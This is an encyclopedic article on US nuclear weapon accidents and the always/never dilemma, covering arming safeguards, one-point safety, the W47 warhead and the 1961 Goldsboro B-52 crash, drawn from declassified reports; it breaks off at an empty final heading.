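# Nuclear weapon accidents and the always/never dilemma

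## How a nuclear weapon is armed, and why "always" pulls against "never"

A nuclear weapon accident is an unplanned event, such as an aircraft crash, a fuel fire or a dropped bomb, that damages a nuclear weapon, scatters its radioactive material or leads to its loss. The US military's code phrase for a serious accident is Broken Arrow. The US Department of Defense acknowledges 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. In many of them the weapon's conventional explosives burned or went off, but none caused a nuclear explosion.

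Countries that keep nuclear weapons for deterrence want them to work whenever a legitimate authority orders their use, and not to go off at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan, another political scientist, defined it more strictly in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his book on accidents and near-accidents in the US nuclear forces. Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. For Sagan, "always" meant being able to destroy an enormous range of Soviet targets at any moment of the year, even after absorbing a nuclear attack. "Never" ruled out serious accidents as well as accidental detonations and unauthorised use. He wrote that the commands in charge "have been asked to do the impossible", and he traced the problems he had found to the limits of organisations in general, not to incompetence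 in those commands.

Engineers meet a narrower form of the dilemma inside the weapon itself.

### Implosion, yield and the firing sequence

A fission explosion needs a supercritical mass, meaning enough fissile material, packed densely enough, for a chain reaction to sustain itself. One way to create this mass is implosion, which Reese outlines in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a source document for a military medical course. High explosive surrounds the nuclear core, or pit. Detonators on the surface of the explosive all fire at the same instant, and the resulting shock wave travels inward and squeezes the core evenly from every side. This evenness matters for safety because, in general, if a fire or an impact sets off the explosive at only one point, the shock wave comes from one side and blows the device apart before it can compress the core properly. Designers later had to make this principle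 a formal requirement, called one-point safety, and check each weapon against it.

A hydrogen bomb has two stages. The first, the primary, is an atomic bomb of the kind just described. Its detonation ignites the secondary, where the thermonuclear reaction takes place. Because the secondary can't ignite without the primary, the primary is the part to worry about in a crash.

A nuclear weapon accident can produce a nuclear yield, which is energy released by a nuclear reaction, or it can disperse plutonium. Under guidelines set out in Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, counted any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive as significant. Plutonium is dispersed when the weapon burns or its chemical explosive detonates, spreading the core as particles. Its alpha radiation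 cannot get through most clothing or the outer skin, so the danger lies in inhaling or swallowing the dust. Reese estimated that cleanup could take months and monitoring years, which is serious but far less so than the fallout from a nuclear blast. In official accident summaries, "detonation" refers to the chemical kind.

A stored weapon has to go through three steps before it implodes. Arming closes switches and brings up the power supply so the weapon can fire. Fuzing determines when it fires, by time, height or impact. Firing sends a burst of high-voltage energy to the detonators. Sandia's engineers made each step hard to trigger by accident. A weapon's battery might store its energy at 28 volts, which is useless to the detonators until another component raises the voltage, and the detonators need far more energy than most stray currents could supply. Some switches require a deliberate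 act by the crew. Others depend on conditions that normally occur only in use. These include a cable that pulls out when the bomb leaves the aircraft, a timer that starts after release, a barometric switch, and an accelerometer that responds only to the sustained push of a rocket motor or the drag of a parachute. The designers could also require the signals to arrive in a particular order.

None of this happens to a bomb lying on a rack, but some of it may happen if the bomber carrying it breaks up in the air. Sandia's engineers wrote in 1961 that nobody should ever assume the risk from such severe environments is negligible.

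### The capsule and the sealed pit

For roughly the first decade, safety depended little on circuitry. In the late 1940s crews kept the nuclear material separate from the rest of the bomb and brought the two together only when the bomber was on its way to the target. Preparing a strike took many hours of complicated work, which was acceptable because planners expected ample warning of a war. In the early 1950s weapons acquired automatic in-flight insertion, a mechanism that pushed a capsule of fissile material into the bomb shortly before use, and preparation time fell to a few hours or less. With no capsule inside, the high explosive could go off and produce a crater but no nuclear yield. R. N. Brodie, who wrote a history of weapon safety at Sandia in the 1980s, described this kind of safety, which anyone could check by looking, as "visible and almost absolute".

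Then three changes came together. Designers adopted the sealed pit, a core permanently enclosed in the explosives, because it made the nuclear design more efficient. The services wanted "wooden bombs", weapons that could sit on a shelf with little or no maintenance, because the growing stockpile was taking up manpower and equipment. And faster Soviet delivery systems shortened the warning time, so a large part of the stockpile went on alert, ready within minutes. The combination suited the military well, but it removed the one safeguard that did not depend on anything working, which was keeping the nuclear capsule out of the weapon. Sandia's engineers now had to rely on what they called "secondary" methods, namely one-point-safe nuclear design and arming circuits that would not operate prematurely. Many older capsule weapons also stayed in service, and on alert these were less safe than the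 new ones, because complete strike readiness defeats the purpose of keeping the capsule out.

Officials were confident about the change. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, shows that in early 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an inadvertent detonation a "negligible factor", arguing that a weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to detonate. That August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had already raised a separate danger, that a crash could set off the high explosive and spread plutonium well beyond the blast area, forcing an evacuation and cleanup. Accidents in Spain and Greenland in the 1960s did scatter plutonium this way.

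### Carlson's percentages

Sandia's own staff were less sure. In February 1959 the laboratory finished a survey of weapon safety, apparently drafted by Carl Carlson, a young physicist there. Sandia did the survey partly because the Defense Department had asked for one and partly because the sealed pit was, in Carlson's words, a "new species". Carlson had to collect accident data from armed services that were reluctant to share it. He then considered how a weapon might go off, from the launch of an armed missile to an "overzealous" officer to a spontaneous component fault. He put the risk of spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million.

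The one-in-a-hundred-million figure covers only what a physicist could calculate in 1959. It excludes human error, which is a large omission, and Carlson did not claim it covered more. Sandia's 1961 follow-up report described human behaviour as the "least understood major factor" in nuclear safety. Carlson wanted more protection against sabotage, impulsive acts and mistakes. One idea under consideration was a "war-peace" switch behind a pane of glass, like a fire alarm, and the Air Force already planned to put a lock and key on the cockpit switch that armed its bombs. He also asked the Pentagon for a single policy covering every hazard, and for a channel that would pass all accident reports to the Atomic Energy Commission.

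He concluded that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". A weapon ready enough to be useful could not be absolutely safe, so designers would have to accept some risk. This made him uncomfortable because he feared that one accidental explosion might look like the start of a surprise attack.

In the same month General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, wanted to change some of the existing safety controls, including the lanyards that pulled safing pins out of the bombs. He thought the chance of an accidental detonation was "extremely remote" and asked for "a point of balance" between safety and the need for reliability and quick reaction.

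### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose the firing circuit runs through *n* switches in series, so that the detonators get their energy only if every switch closes. Each switch closes by accident with probability *p* and fails to close on command with probability *q*. If the switches are independent, accidental firing has probability *p*ⁿ, because all of them must go wrong together. A dud has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, because one stuck switch is enough. Take *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, which are illustrative values and not measurements of any real weapon:

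| Switches in series | Accidental firing | Dud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2.97% |

Each extra switch makes accidental firing a thousand times less likely but turns roughly one more weapon in a hundred into a dud. The weapon laboratories and the Defense Department had agreed to strive for a reliability of 0.995 in most weapons, or one dud in 200. On the values above, a single switch already misses that target. Three switches in series would meet it only if each failed to work on command no more than about once in 600 times, and only if no other part of the weapon failed. The laboratories also conceded that nobody could afford enough tests to prove that weapons met this target.

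Wiring switches in parallel, so that closing any one of them is enough, reverses the effect. Two in parallel cut duds to 1 in 10,000 but double accidental firing to about 2 in 1,000. Two parallel pairs wired in series give accidental firing of about 4 in a million and duds of about 2 in 10,000, both better than a single switch. With enough good components, a designer can therefore improve both safety and reliability, though this takes more parts and makes the weapon more complex. In its 1961 report, Sandia wrote that safety and reliability "often work against each other", but its engineers argued that careful design might make weapons much safer with a negligible operational loss. They added that a safer weapon might make a higher state of readiness tolerable.

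These calculations assume that the switches fail independently, but an accident can make them fail together. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that a single event, such as a crushed wiring bundle, bypasses every switch. The chance of accidental firing with three switches is then about 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a billion. A third switch barely reduces that chance but still adds a percentage point of duds. Sandia's engineers called a version of this problem a "sneak circuit", in which parts that are safe individually interact to produce something unsafe. To guard against it, they used components that respond to different and unrelated conditions, which explains the assortment of cables, timers and pressure switches. The same concern led to the strong links in later weapons, which are switches that open the way to the firing circuit only on a unique signal.

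The bomb racks had a simpler version of the same problem. On early racks a locking pin kept the bomb from falling, and crews removed it for takeoff and landing so that they could jettison the weapon in an emergency. With the pin out, a single failure could drop the bomb. In May 1957 a crewman on a B-36 approaching Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, touched an exposed release cable. The bomb tore away the bomb bay doors, fell 1,700 feet and blew a crater about 25 feet across. In March 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina, where the explosive wrecked a family's house and injured six people. Neither bomb had its capsule inserted. According to the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), the Air Force then ordered crews to lock the bombs in, which made accidental drops rarer but a crash with the bomb aboard more dangerous. A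 lock that the crew could open and close from the cockpit in flight eventually eased both problems.

### The list of 32 accidents

Most discussion of how weapons behaved in real accidents starts from the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*. Researchers from the Defense and Energy departments compiled it in December 1980 and January 1981, a few months after a Titan II missile exploded in its silo at Damascus, Arkansas. They went through the available service records and applied the definition then current. An accident was an unexpected event involving nuclear weapons or their components that led to any one of these:

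- an accidental or unauthorised launch or use that could risk war;
- a nuclear detonation;
- a non-nuclear detonation, or burning, of a weapon or radioactive component;
- radioactive contamination;
- the seizure, theft or loss of a weapon or radioactive component, including jettisoning it;
- a public hazard, "actual or implied".

The count depends heavily on how one reads that definition. The researchers left out a Navy warhead that came off its missile in 1966, fell about eight feet and was dented, which they classed as an incident. They also left out four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, which is harder to explain. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, know of no reason for the omission and point out that the Defense Department had disclosed at least two of the failures to the press at the time. They count about 66 US accidents,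 a higher total partly because they use a 1957 definition that included major mechanical damage even without fire, explosion or contamination.

The record for the early years is even less reliable, because no formal reporting procedure existed before 1958. Sandia's 1961 report lists 22 accidents through September 1961, counting only those that involved war-reserve weapons and of which the laboratory had official notice. The Defense Department's list also has 22 for that period, but only 18 accidents appear on both. Sandia's other four include a 1956 bomb drop at Loring Air Force Base in Maine that smashed six detonators, and a 1959 storage fire started by a faulty heater. The Defense Department's researchers said it was "possible but not likely" that an early accident had gone unreported.

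In nine of the 32 accidents, no fissile capsule was present (one bomb carried a dummy). In four more, the capsule was on the aircraft but outside the weapon, and in another a B-47 vanished over the Mediterranean with two capsules and no bomb. A nuclear explosion was physically impossible in all fourteen cases, whatever the switches did, and all fourteen happened before October 1959. Two later accidents, an explosion at a Texas dismantling site in 1963 and an aircraft fire in Ohio in 1965, involved only weapon components. That leaves at most sixteen in which a complete weapon's own safety devices had to prevent a nuclear explosion, including a 1968 loss at sea whose details the Department kept classified. The absence of a nuclear detonation in about half of the 32 accidents is therefore evidence for the removable capsule, which the United States had given up, and not for the switches that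 replaced it.

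## One-point safety: when the explosives go off by accident

Arming switches guard only against a nuclear explosion started through the detonators. A fire or a hard impact can set off the high explosive directly, with no electrical signal. Whether a nuclear explosion follows then depends on how the core and the explosive around it behave.

An accidental detonation usually starts at a single point and takes time to spread through the rest of the explosive. The resulting uneven shock should blow the core apart before a chain reaction can release much energy. However, it still briefly compresses the fissile material, and in some designs that may be enough to produce a small nuclear yield.

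One-point safety was hardly an issue for the early capsule weapons, but it became pressing with the boosted primary, first tested in 1955. In a boosted primary, a little deuterium and tritium (heavy forms of hydrogen) undergo fusion and release neutrons that greatly increase the fission yield. Boosting made weapons smaller, lighter and more reliable. But *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a Los Alamos account of the period, explains that it also made mechanical separation of the core and explosive difficult and sometimes impossible. Designers now needed a weapon that would give no nuclear yield if its explosive went off at a single point, even when fully assembled. The computers and physical models of the 1950s could not predict this reliably, so the laboratories had to set off the explosive at one point in a nuclear test and measure the yield. It was essentially zero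 for a safe design but could equal tons of high explosive for an unsafe one.

### A warning during the test moratorium

More than a third of the 29 Los Alamos tests of boosted designs in the 1955, 1956 and 1957 series were safety tests. The last series before the United States suspended testing on October 31, 1958, dealt almost entirely with one-point safety. Some designs passed and others failed, for reasons nobody understood at the time. The laboratories went ahead and produced the ones they believed were safe.

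In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported after a closer look at the data that the result of a test seemed to depend critically on which point of the explosive went off first. This explained why some weapons had failed, but it also cast doubt on those that had passed, since a weapon that gave no yield when detonated at one point might give one when detonated at another. They warned that several systems in or near the stockpile "may not be one-point safe".

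The safety of four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958 was suddenly in doubt. The military restricted how crews could handle them, and production of some stopped. One was the B28, an early thermonuclear bomb with a boosted primary. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in the Livermore weapons laboratory's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, write that the Strategic Air Command put its missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension, and that "in effect, the B28 was grounded". Concern that the bomb might not meet the "never" requirement had made a frontline weapon unavailable, compromising the "always" requirement before any accident happened.

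Los Alamos could redesign the weapons, but that seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out. Or it could add a mechanical safing device, a part that physically prevents a nuclear yield until arming moves it out of the way. Thorn and Westervelt call this option "very undesirable" and, for some important weapons, not feasible.

### The hydronuclear experiments

In August 1959 the laboratory proposed hydronuclear experiments, which would provide some information without a full test. Each would fire a weapon's explosive around far too little fissile material to cause a nuclear explosion. The first shot would use so little that no chain reaction was possible. Each later shot would use slightly more, until instruments detected neutrons beginning to multiply, and the series would stop below an agreed energy limit. The designers could judge from the trend how the real weapon would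 behave.

The experiments were politically delicate because the United States had publicly stopped testing. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that his staff be confident the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the President understood it. Eisenhower approved the experiments in secret, on the understanding that no yield would exceed the equivalent of one pound of high explosive. The message Bradbury received, dated December 31, 1959, classed them as "not a nuclear weapon test".

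Los Alamos fired the first shot on January 12, 1960 and eight more by February 11, using each result to plan the next. It buried these early shots 50 to 100 feet underground. A second series tested the same design, set off at a different point, and the team then moved on to another design. By April 1 it had answered the most urgent questions, and the largest nuclear energy release had been equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos carried out 35 such experiments, and Livermore a smaller number in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos release, four-tenths of a pound, came from a modified unboosted design in June 1961. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist whom members of Congress later asked for an independent review, thought a containment vessel could hold such small yields, but Thorn and Westervelt record that earlier attempts with vessels had failed.

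Which weapons the experiments could fix depended on luck. Los Alamos already had a safer version of the first weapon that had been through a full nuclear test before the moratorium, so the Air Force could have its bombs converted with confidence. Miller and colleagues give the same account of the B28. For another weapon, not yet in production, the experiments showed what a one-point-safe design would look like but not how large an explosion it would produce when used. That weapon had to wait until well after testing resumed in late 1961, and Los Alamos needed a long series of tests to reach a version that was both safe and adequate.

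Thorn and Westervelt credit the conversion with reducing the danger in the 1966 crash at Palomares, Spain, where high explosive detonated and scattered plutonium without a nuclear yield. They estimate that the unmodified weapon would have been over a thousand times more likely to produce a significant nuclear yield. If the converted bomb only just met the later limit of one in a million, the risk with the old one would have been more than one in a thousand for each such detonation. The factor is hard to check because the details of the experiments remained classified, and both men were arguing for continued nuclear testing. There is much less doubt that the conversion reduced the risk.

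### The W47: a safety device that made duds

Livermore chose a mechanical safeguard for the W47, the warhead for Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile. A one-point test of its primary in October 1958 reportedly gave a yield of around 100 tons, far too high for a weapon that sailors would live beside for months. The testing moratorium began within weeks, and Polaris was due at sea in 1960. Because they could not test a new primary, the designers put neutron-absorbing material inside the core to stop a chain reaction if the explosive went off by accident. A small motor would pull the material out during arming.

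The warhead now depended on a part that had to move on command after sitting still for years. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear weapon safety, a routine examination in 1963 found corrosion inside the cores. The absorbing material was sticking, and the motor was too weak to withdraw it. A warhead in this condition could have flown to its target and fired its explosive on time without producing a nuclear explosion.

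Schlosser puts the share of probable duds at perhaps 75% or more, while other published estimates start at about half. Inspection can show how many devices are corroded, but the number of motors that would have failed in flight is partly a guess, which may explain the range. Miller and colleagues list the W47 among three Livermore designs with problems that nuclear tests uncovered and that took further tests to resolve, whereas Schlosser writes that an inspection revealed the trouble. Both accounts may be right, since Miller and colleagues add that some warheads had several problems.

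An early Polaris submarine carried 16 missiles with one warhead each. At the published estimates, 8 to 12 of those warheads would have failed, whereas the laboratories' general target of one dud in 200 would mean about one dud in every twelve submarine loads. Even with two warheads aimed at each target, the chance that at least one worked would have been only about 44% (1 − 0.75²), assuming three duds in four and independent failures. Warheads of the same age and batch probably corroded together, which would make the real chance lower. Deterrence presumably survived, since Moscow had no reason to suspect the fault either, but a war plan would have failed.

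Livermore spent about four years trying to repair the mechanism, then replaced the warheads with ones whose cores were one-point safe by design. It could do this because testing had resumed. The W47 stayed in the stockpile until 1974.

The weapons laboratories used cases like this to argue against a test ban. Miller and colleagues counted six of the 16 Livermore designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 as having problems whose resolution involved nuclear tests. Kidder, whom Congress asked to look at the same question, disagreed. According to Marsh's (1993) study for the US Navy, *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, Kidder concluded that the troubles of 14 designs since 1958 had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable. Kidder's argument is stronger in the case of the W47, which was a rushed fix under a test ban. Even Miller and colleagues accept that some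 early problems were consequences of the moratorium and had long been solved. The W47 still matters a great deal for the design of safeguards, because its safing device failed in the safe direction and nothing in the submarine's normal routine would have revealed it.

### The 1968 rule

The four-pound threshold was already in use by 1961, but there was no uniform limit on the probability of exceeding it. Safety requirements varied from weapon to weapon and were listed in each one's military characteristics, the document in which the Defense Department specified what the warhead had to do.

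In April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Defense Department to the Atomic Energy Commission, set a common rule. If the high explosive detonates at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT equivalent must not exceed one in a million. This safety must be "inherent in the nuclear design", obtained without a nuclear safing device. Kidder's 1991 report to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, reprints the rule.

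No laboratory could demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure probability by repeated testing. Miller and colleagues note that a stockpile weapon usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests of all kinds. Even ten clean one-point tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability was below about 26%. Showing one in a million this way would take roughly three million clean tests. The figure therefore rests on a physical argument. Designers look for the worst place for a detonation to start, test there, and argue that variations between individual weapons cannot push the yield past the limit. The weak step is finding the worst place, which is where the 1958 tests went wrong. Kidder reports that computers could not simulate the problem in three dimensions with moderate accuracy until about 1988. Even then, designers used the simulations to help choose the point and a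 nuclear test to determine whether the weapon was safe.

The requirement that safety be inherent looks sensible after the W47, and Sandia's engineers had seen another reason for it in 1961. If a weapon is one-point safe only because of a mechanical device, an accident that operates the device early leaves the weapon exposed to any stray detonation. Designers must therefore protect both the device and the firing circuit, whereas with an inherently safe core they need to protect only the firing circuit.

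Kidder nonetheless thought the requirement should be reconsidered. A core that is safe against detonation at one point may not be safe against detonation at several, and he warned that near-simultaneous detonations close to the warhead's own detonators would "surely" produce a large nuclear yield. He argued that only mechanical safing can strictly protect a sealed-pit weapon against that. Sandia had similarly observed that if a device protects against detonation at any number of points, keeping it from operating early is enough to prevent a nuclear yield, even if the whole firing circuit goes off. A warhead with such a device could therefore be safer than one without it, even if only the second meets the 1968 rule.

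The rule allowed mechanical safing but required the core to be one-point safe without it. Designers could use both, but this added a part that had to work when the weapon was used. Kidder wrote that by 1991 mechanical safing had been in successful use for more than 20 years, so the corrosion in the W47 was evidently a fault of that particular device. He had proposed mechanical safing in his 1990 reply to Congress, *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, as a stopgap for older weapons awaiting retirement.

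### What the rule leaves open

One-point safety assumes that the explosives start to detonate at only one point. In 1990, reviewers worried that a burning or exploding Trident II missile might throw several fragments into a W88 warhead and set off its explosives at more than one point. The rule also depends on having found the worst point for a detonation to start. In 1988, new calculations cast doubt on the one-point safety of the W79 artillery shell, which had been in service for years.

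One-point safety does not cover the spread of plutonium, because it applies only once the explosive has detonated and is already turning the core to dust. According to Kidder, a detonation typically contaminates an area about a hundred times larger than a fire in which the explosive burns, because it turns most of the plutonium into particles around a thousandth of a millimetre across, which the wind can carry and people can inhale. The panel of physicists that reviewed weapon safety for Congress in 1990 estimated that such a detonation in one typical warhead would contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres and cost at least half a billion dollars to clean up. At that time the United States had no numerical safety standard for plutonium dispersal.

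Preventing dispersal means keeping the explosive from detonating. Insensitive high explosive, which entered the US stockpile in 1979, makes an accidental detonation much less likely because it takes an impact at around 1,200 miles per hour to set it off, compared with about 100 for conventional high explosive. But it carries only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it, and on a missile the added weight and bulk reduce the range, yield or number of warheads.

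## Goldsboro, 1961: how the arming sequence ran during a crash

In the crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, one of the two bombs on board went through most of the steps that set off all its detonators together. One-point safety does not protect against that. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) in *The final switch*, the crash is therefore not covered by the common argument that an implosion bomb can hardly go off by accident because its explosive has to detonate evenly from every side.

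Early on 24 January 1961 a B-52G bomber was returning to its base at Goldsboro with two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 3.8 megatons. It had been flying on airborne alert, the US practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. H. D. Bickelman, whom Sandia sent to the site, describes the accident in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961). During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak became a rupture, and the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes. The pilot brought it inland and lost control at about 10,000 feet while checking how it would handle on landing. Five of the eight crew survived, and they reported that when they bailed out both bombs were still aboard and all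 the switches were on "safe". The aircraft then broke up, and both bombs came out.

The crew had followed the alert rules, which required a locked and sealed bomb rack, cockpit arming controls sealed on "safe", and pins through the rods that start each bomb's arming sequence.

### How a Mark 39 armed itself in normal use

To drop the bomb in war, the crew first pulled out the safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. They then had to operate two cockpit controls, the T-380 readiness switch and the T-249 control box. According to the National Security Archive (2022), safety experts had wanted the readiness switch because they thought it "too easy to arm a bomb" with the T-249 alone, and the new switch involved a second crew member. Together, the two controls sent a 28-volt signal that turned the bomb's internal arm/safe switch to "arm" (Sandia also called this type a ready/safe switch).

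After release, the bomb did the rest:

1. As it fell away, the arming rods pulled out and worked a small pulse generator, the Bisch generator.
2. The pulse started a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer.
3. Once the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed. Battery current could then flow through the arm/safe switch to a second switch, the high-voltage safing switch, which connected the firing set.
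4. When the timer ran out, it started a high-voltage battery, which charged the firing set's capacitors to about 2,500 volts.
5. On impact, a crush switch in the nose released this charge into the detonators.

If the arm/safe switch stayed on "safe", no current reached the high-voltage safing switch and the capacitors could not charge, but the rest of the sequence could still run.

### Weapon 1: stopped by the arm/safe switch

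The bomb from the rear bay, which investigators called Weapon 1, left the aircraft at about 9,000 feet. The holes for its safing pins showed no damage, so Bickelman concluded that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as if a crew member had pulled them. The forces of the break-up had tugged on the lanyard.

With the pins gone, the rods came out as the bomb fell. The generator worked, the low-voltage battery fired and the parachute opened. The pressure switch closed all its contacts, the timer ran its full 42 seconds, and the high-voltage battery fired. The bomb landed upright with its nose 18 inches deep in sandy soil and its parachute hanging in the trees. The impact crushed the contact fuze, and in a war the bomb would have detonated at that moment.

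The arm/safe switch was still on "safe", so the high-voltage safing switch had not moved and the capacitors held no charge. The tritium that boosts the primary was still in its reservoir.

### Weapon 2: too little time, and a misleading switch

Weapon 2, from the forward bay, seems to have left the aircraft attached to its rack. Searchers found the rack near the tail wreckage, about a mile from the main crash site, essentially intact and with a large piece of the aircraft attached. The rods could not come out until the bomb separated from the rack, so the bomb's arming sequence started late, at an altitude Bickelman estimated at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. The parachute did not open, although its release mechanism had worked, and nobody could explain why.

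Weapon 2's timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds when the bomb hit the ground, so the high-voltage battery never fired. The bomb could not have detonated through its firing circuit, whatever the position of its arm/safe switch. Even if it had fallen freely from 9,000 feet, it would have reached the ground in roughly 24 seconds, or a little longer with air resistance. Without a parachute, the Mark 39 needed a release height of at least 35,000 feet for the timer to finish. Weapon 1's timer ran for the full 42 seconds only because a parachute slowed the bomb's fall. Designers had included the parachute partly to give the bomber time to escape.

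The impact left a crater five feet deep and nine feet across, and people at the site first assumed that the high explosive had gone off. When diggers reached the arm/safe switch days later, its indicator showed "arm". Jack ReVelle, a bomb disposal officer at the site, never forgot his sergeant telling him this. The switch had been on "safe" when the bomb left the aircraft. Laboratory examination found that the shock of landing had turned the indicator to "arm" but had also separated the moving contacts from the cams that drove them, and the contacts had never reached the armed position.

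The diggers recovered the primary at a depth of about 20 feet, with its explosive broken up but undetonated. They never found the secondary, which contained highly enriched uranium. The government later paid the landowner $1,000 for a permanent restriction on digging below five feet.

The table combines Bickelman's findings with those of Ross Speer, who observed for the Atomic Energy Commission.

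| Component | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Bisch generator | Worked | Worked |
| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
| Timer | Ran its full 42 seconds | Stopped at 12–15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | Safe | Indicator on "arm", contacts never armed |
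| High-voltage safing switch | Safe | Destroyed on impact |
| Firing capacitors | Uncharged | Uncharged |

Later accounts often mix up the two bombs. On 10 June 2014, Boing Boing's *new truths revealed about 1961* (2014) repeated a National Security Archive summary, which claimed that the bomb with the "armed" switch could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged its contacts. The next day, the Archive removed that claim and described the bomb, Weapon 2, as "not close to detonation". The revised wording fits the evidence, since even working contacts would have had no power from a high-voltage battery.

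Brodie's 1987 history of weapon safety at Sandia contains a different error. In the passage Wellerstein quotes, Brodie writes that only one bomb lost its pin and that the explosive in the other detonated on impact. Bickelman's team found the pins out of both bombs and no sign of a detonation in either. Brodie may have repeated the first guess made at the crater. The 1961 reports are more reliable here because the people who wrote them examined the parts.

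### Did three of four safeguards fail?

The best-known version of the story comes from a memo that Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in October 1969 to correct a popular account of the accident. He titled it "Goldsboro Revisited", with "How I Learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb" as one of two alternative titles. Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act, and press reports made it public in September 2013, including the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Jones concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. Writers soon condensed this into a count of failed safety devices, as when Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) that three of the bomb's four "fail safe" devices had failed.

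The claim can only apply to Weapon 1, and "failed" is the wrong word for most of its devices. If the four are the pins, the pressure switch, the timer and the arm/safe switch, then the pins did fail, because only a deliberate pull by the crew should have removed them. The pressure switch and timer worked correctly. They were meant to keep the bomb inert until it fell from an aircraft, and Weapon 1 had fallen from one. Such devices can't distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one, a problem that Sandia engineer Jason Weaver raises in his 2014 paper *One in a Million, Given the Accident*.

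Ground crews had run into the same weakness with training bombs. The first entry in *Accidents and Incidents* (1967), a Defense Department list of mishaps since 1957, describes a crew unloading an inert Mark 6 with its arming wires still attached to the aircraft. As they lowered the bomb, the wires pulled out, and the firing sequence ran to the detonators. The list mentions three reports of very similar accidents.

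Counting the safeguards also makes them look more independent than they were. The break-up pulled the pins and dropped the bomb. The fall satisfied the pressure switch and, with the parachute open, lasted long enough for the timer to finish. One event therefore got past three barriers, much like the crushed wiring bundle in the earlier example. The high-voltage safing switch was also on "safe", but it was not a fifth barrier because it took its signal through the arm/safe switch and would have followed it.

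The cockpit controls did matter, since they sent no arming signal. But they could not stop a stray current that entered the wiring between the cockpit and the bomb. (The National Security Archive calls the switch that saved Weapon 1 the T-249, which was the cockpit control box. Bickelman's report places the arm/safe switch, a separate part with the number MC-772, inside the bomb.)

One switch did prevent a full-scale explosion, but the rest of the bomb did not malfunction, contrary to the popular account. This is more worrying than a malfunction, because better-made timers and pressure switches would have behaved the same way.

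### Why Sandia's verdicts differ

Sandia's reports from February 1961 agree with Jones on nearly all the facts but reach a calmer conclusion. Bickelman wrote that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. In Sandia's other, more detailed analysis, J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland also found that the arm/safe switch had worked as designed, but they thought the pins could not "be relied upon" to keep the sequence from starting in this kind of accident. The Energy Department released a much fuller version of their analysis in 2021.

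The 1961 investigators mainly asked whether each part had worked as designed, while Jones asked whether the design was good enough. He thought it "credible" that a short circuit during a mid-air break-up could send current down the arming line, in which case the Mark 39 "could have given a nuclear blast". He judged that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert in a B-52. Bill Stevens, another Sandia safety engineer, described both views in an internal Sandia film. He said that some people could say "the bomb worked exactly like designed", while others could say that every switch but one had operated.

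Robert McNamara had been Secretary of Defense for a few days when the bomber crashed. In January 1963 he told a meeting of defence and State Department officials that crashes in North Carolina and Texas had come within "the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross," of a nuclear explosion. He was arguing against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, so he had a reason to stress the danger. His description is fair for Weapon 1, since Jones had crossed wires in mind too. It fits the Texas crash less well, if he meant the burning B-47 that crashed near Abilene in 1958. The high explosive in that aircraft's bomb detonated without a nuclear yield, and the outcome depended on how the core behaved.

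Wellerstein sides with Jones, largely because the alarming statements come from Sandia's own engineers and not from opponents of nuclear weapons. He estimates that if Weapon 1 had exploded, hazardous fallout could have covered tens of thousands of square miles, with lethal levels over nearly a thousand of them. The bomb would have exploded at ground level, producing far more fallout than an air burst.

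### The switch's record

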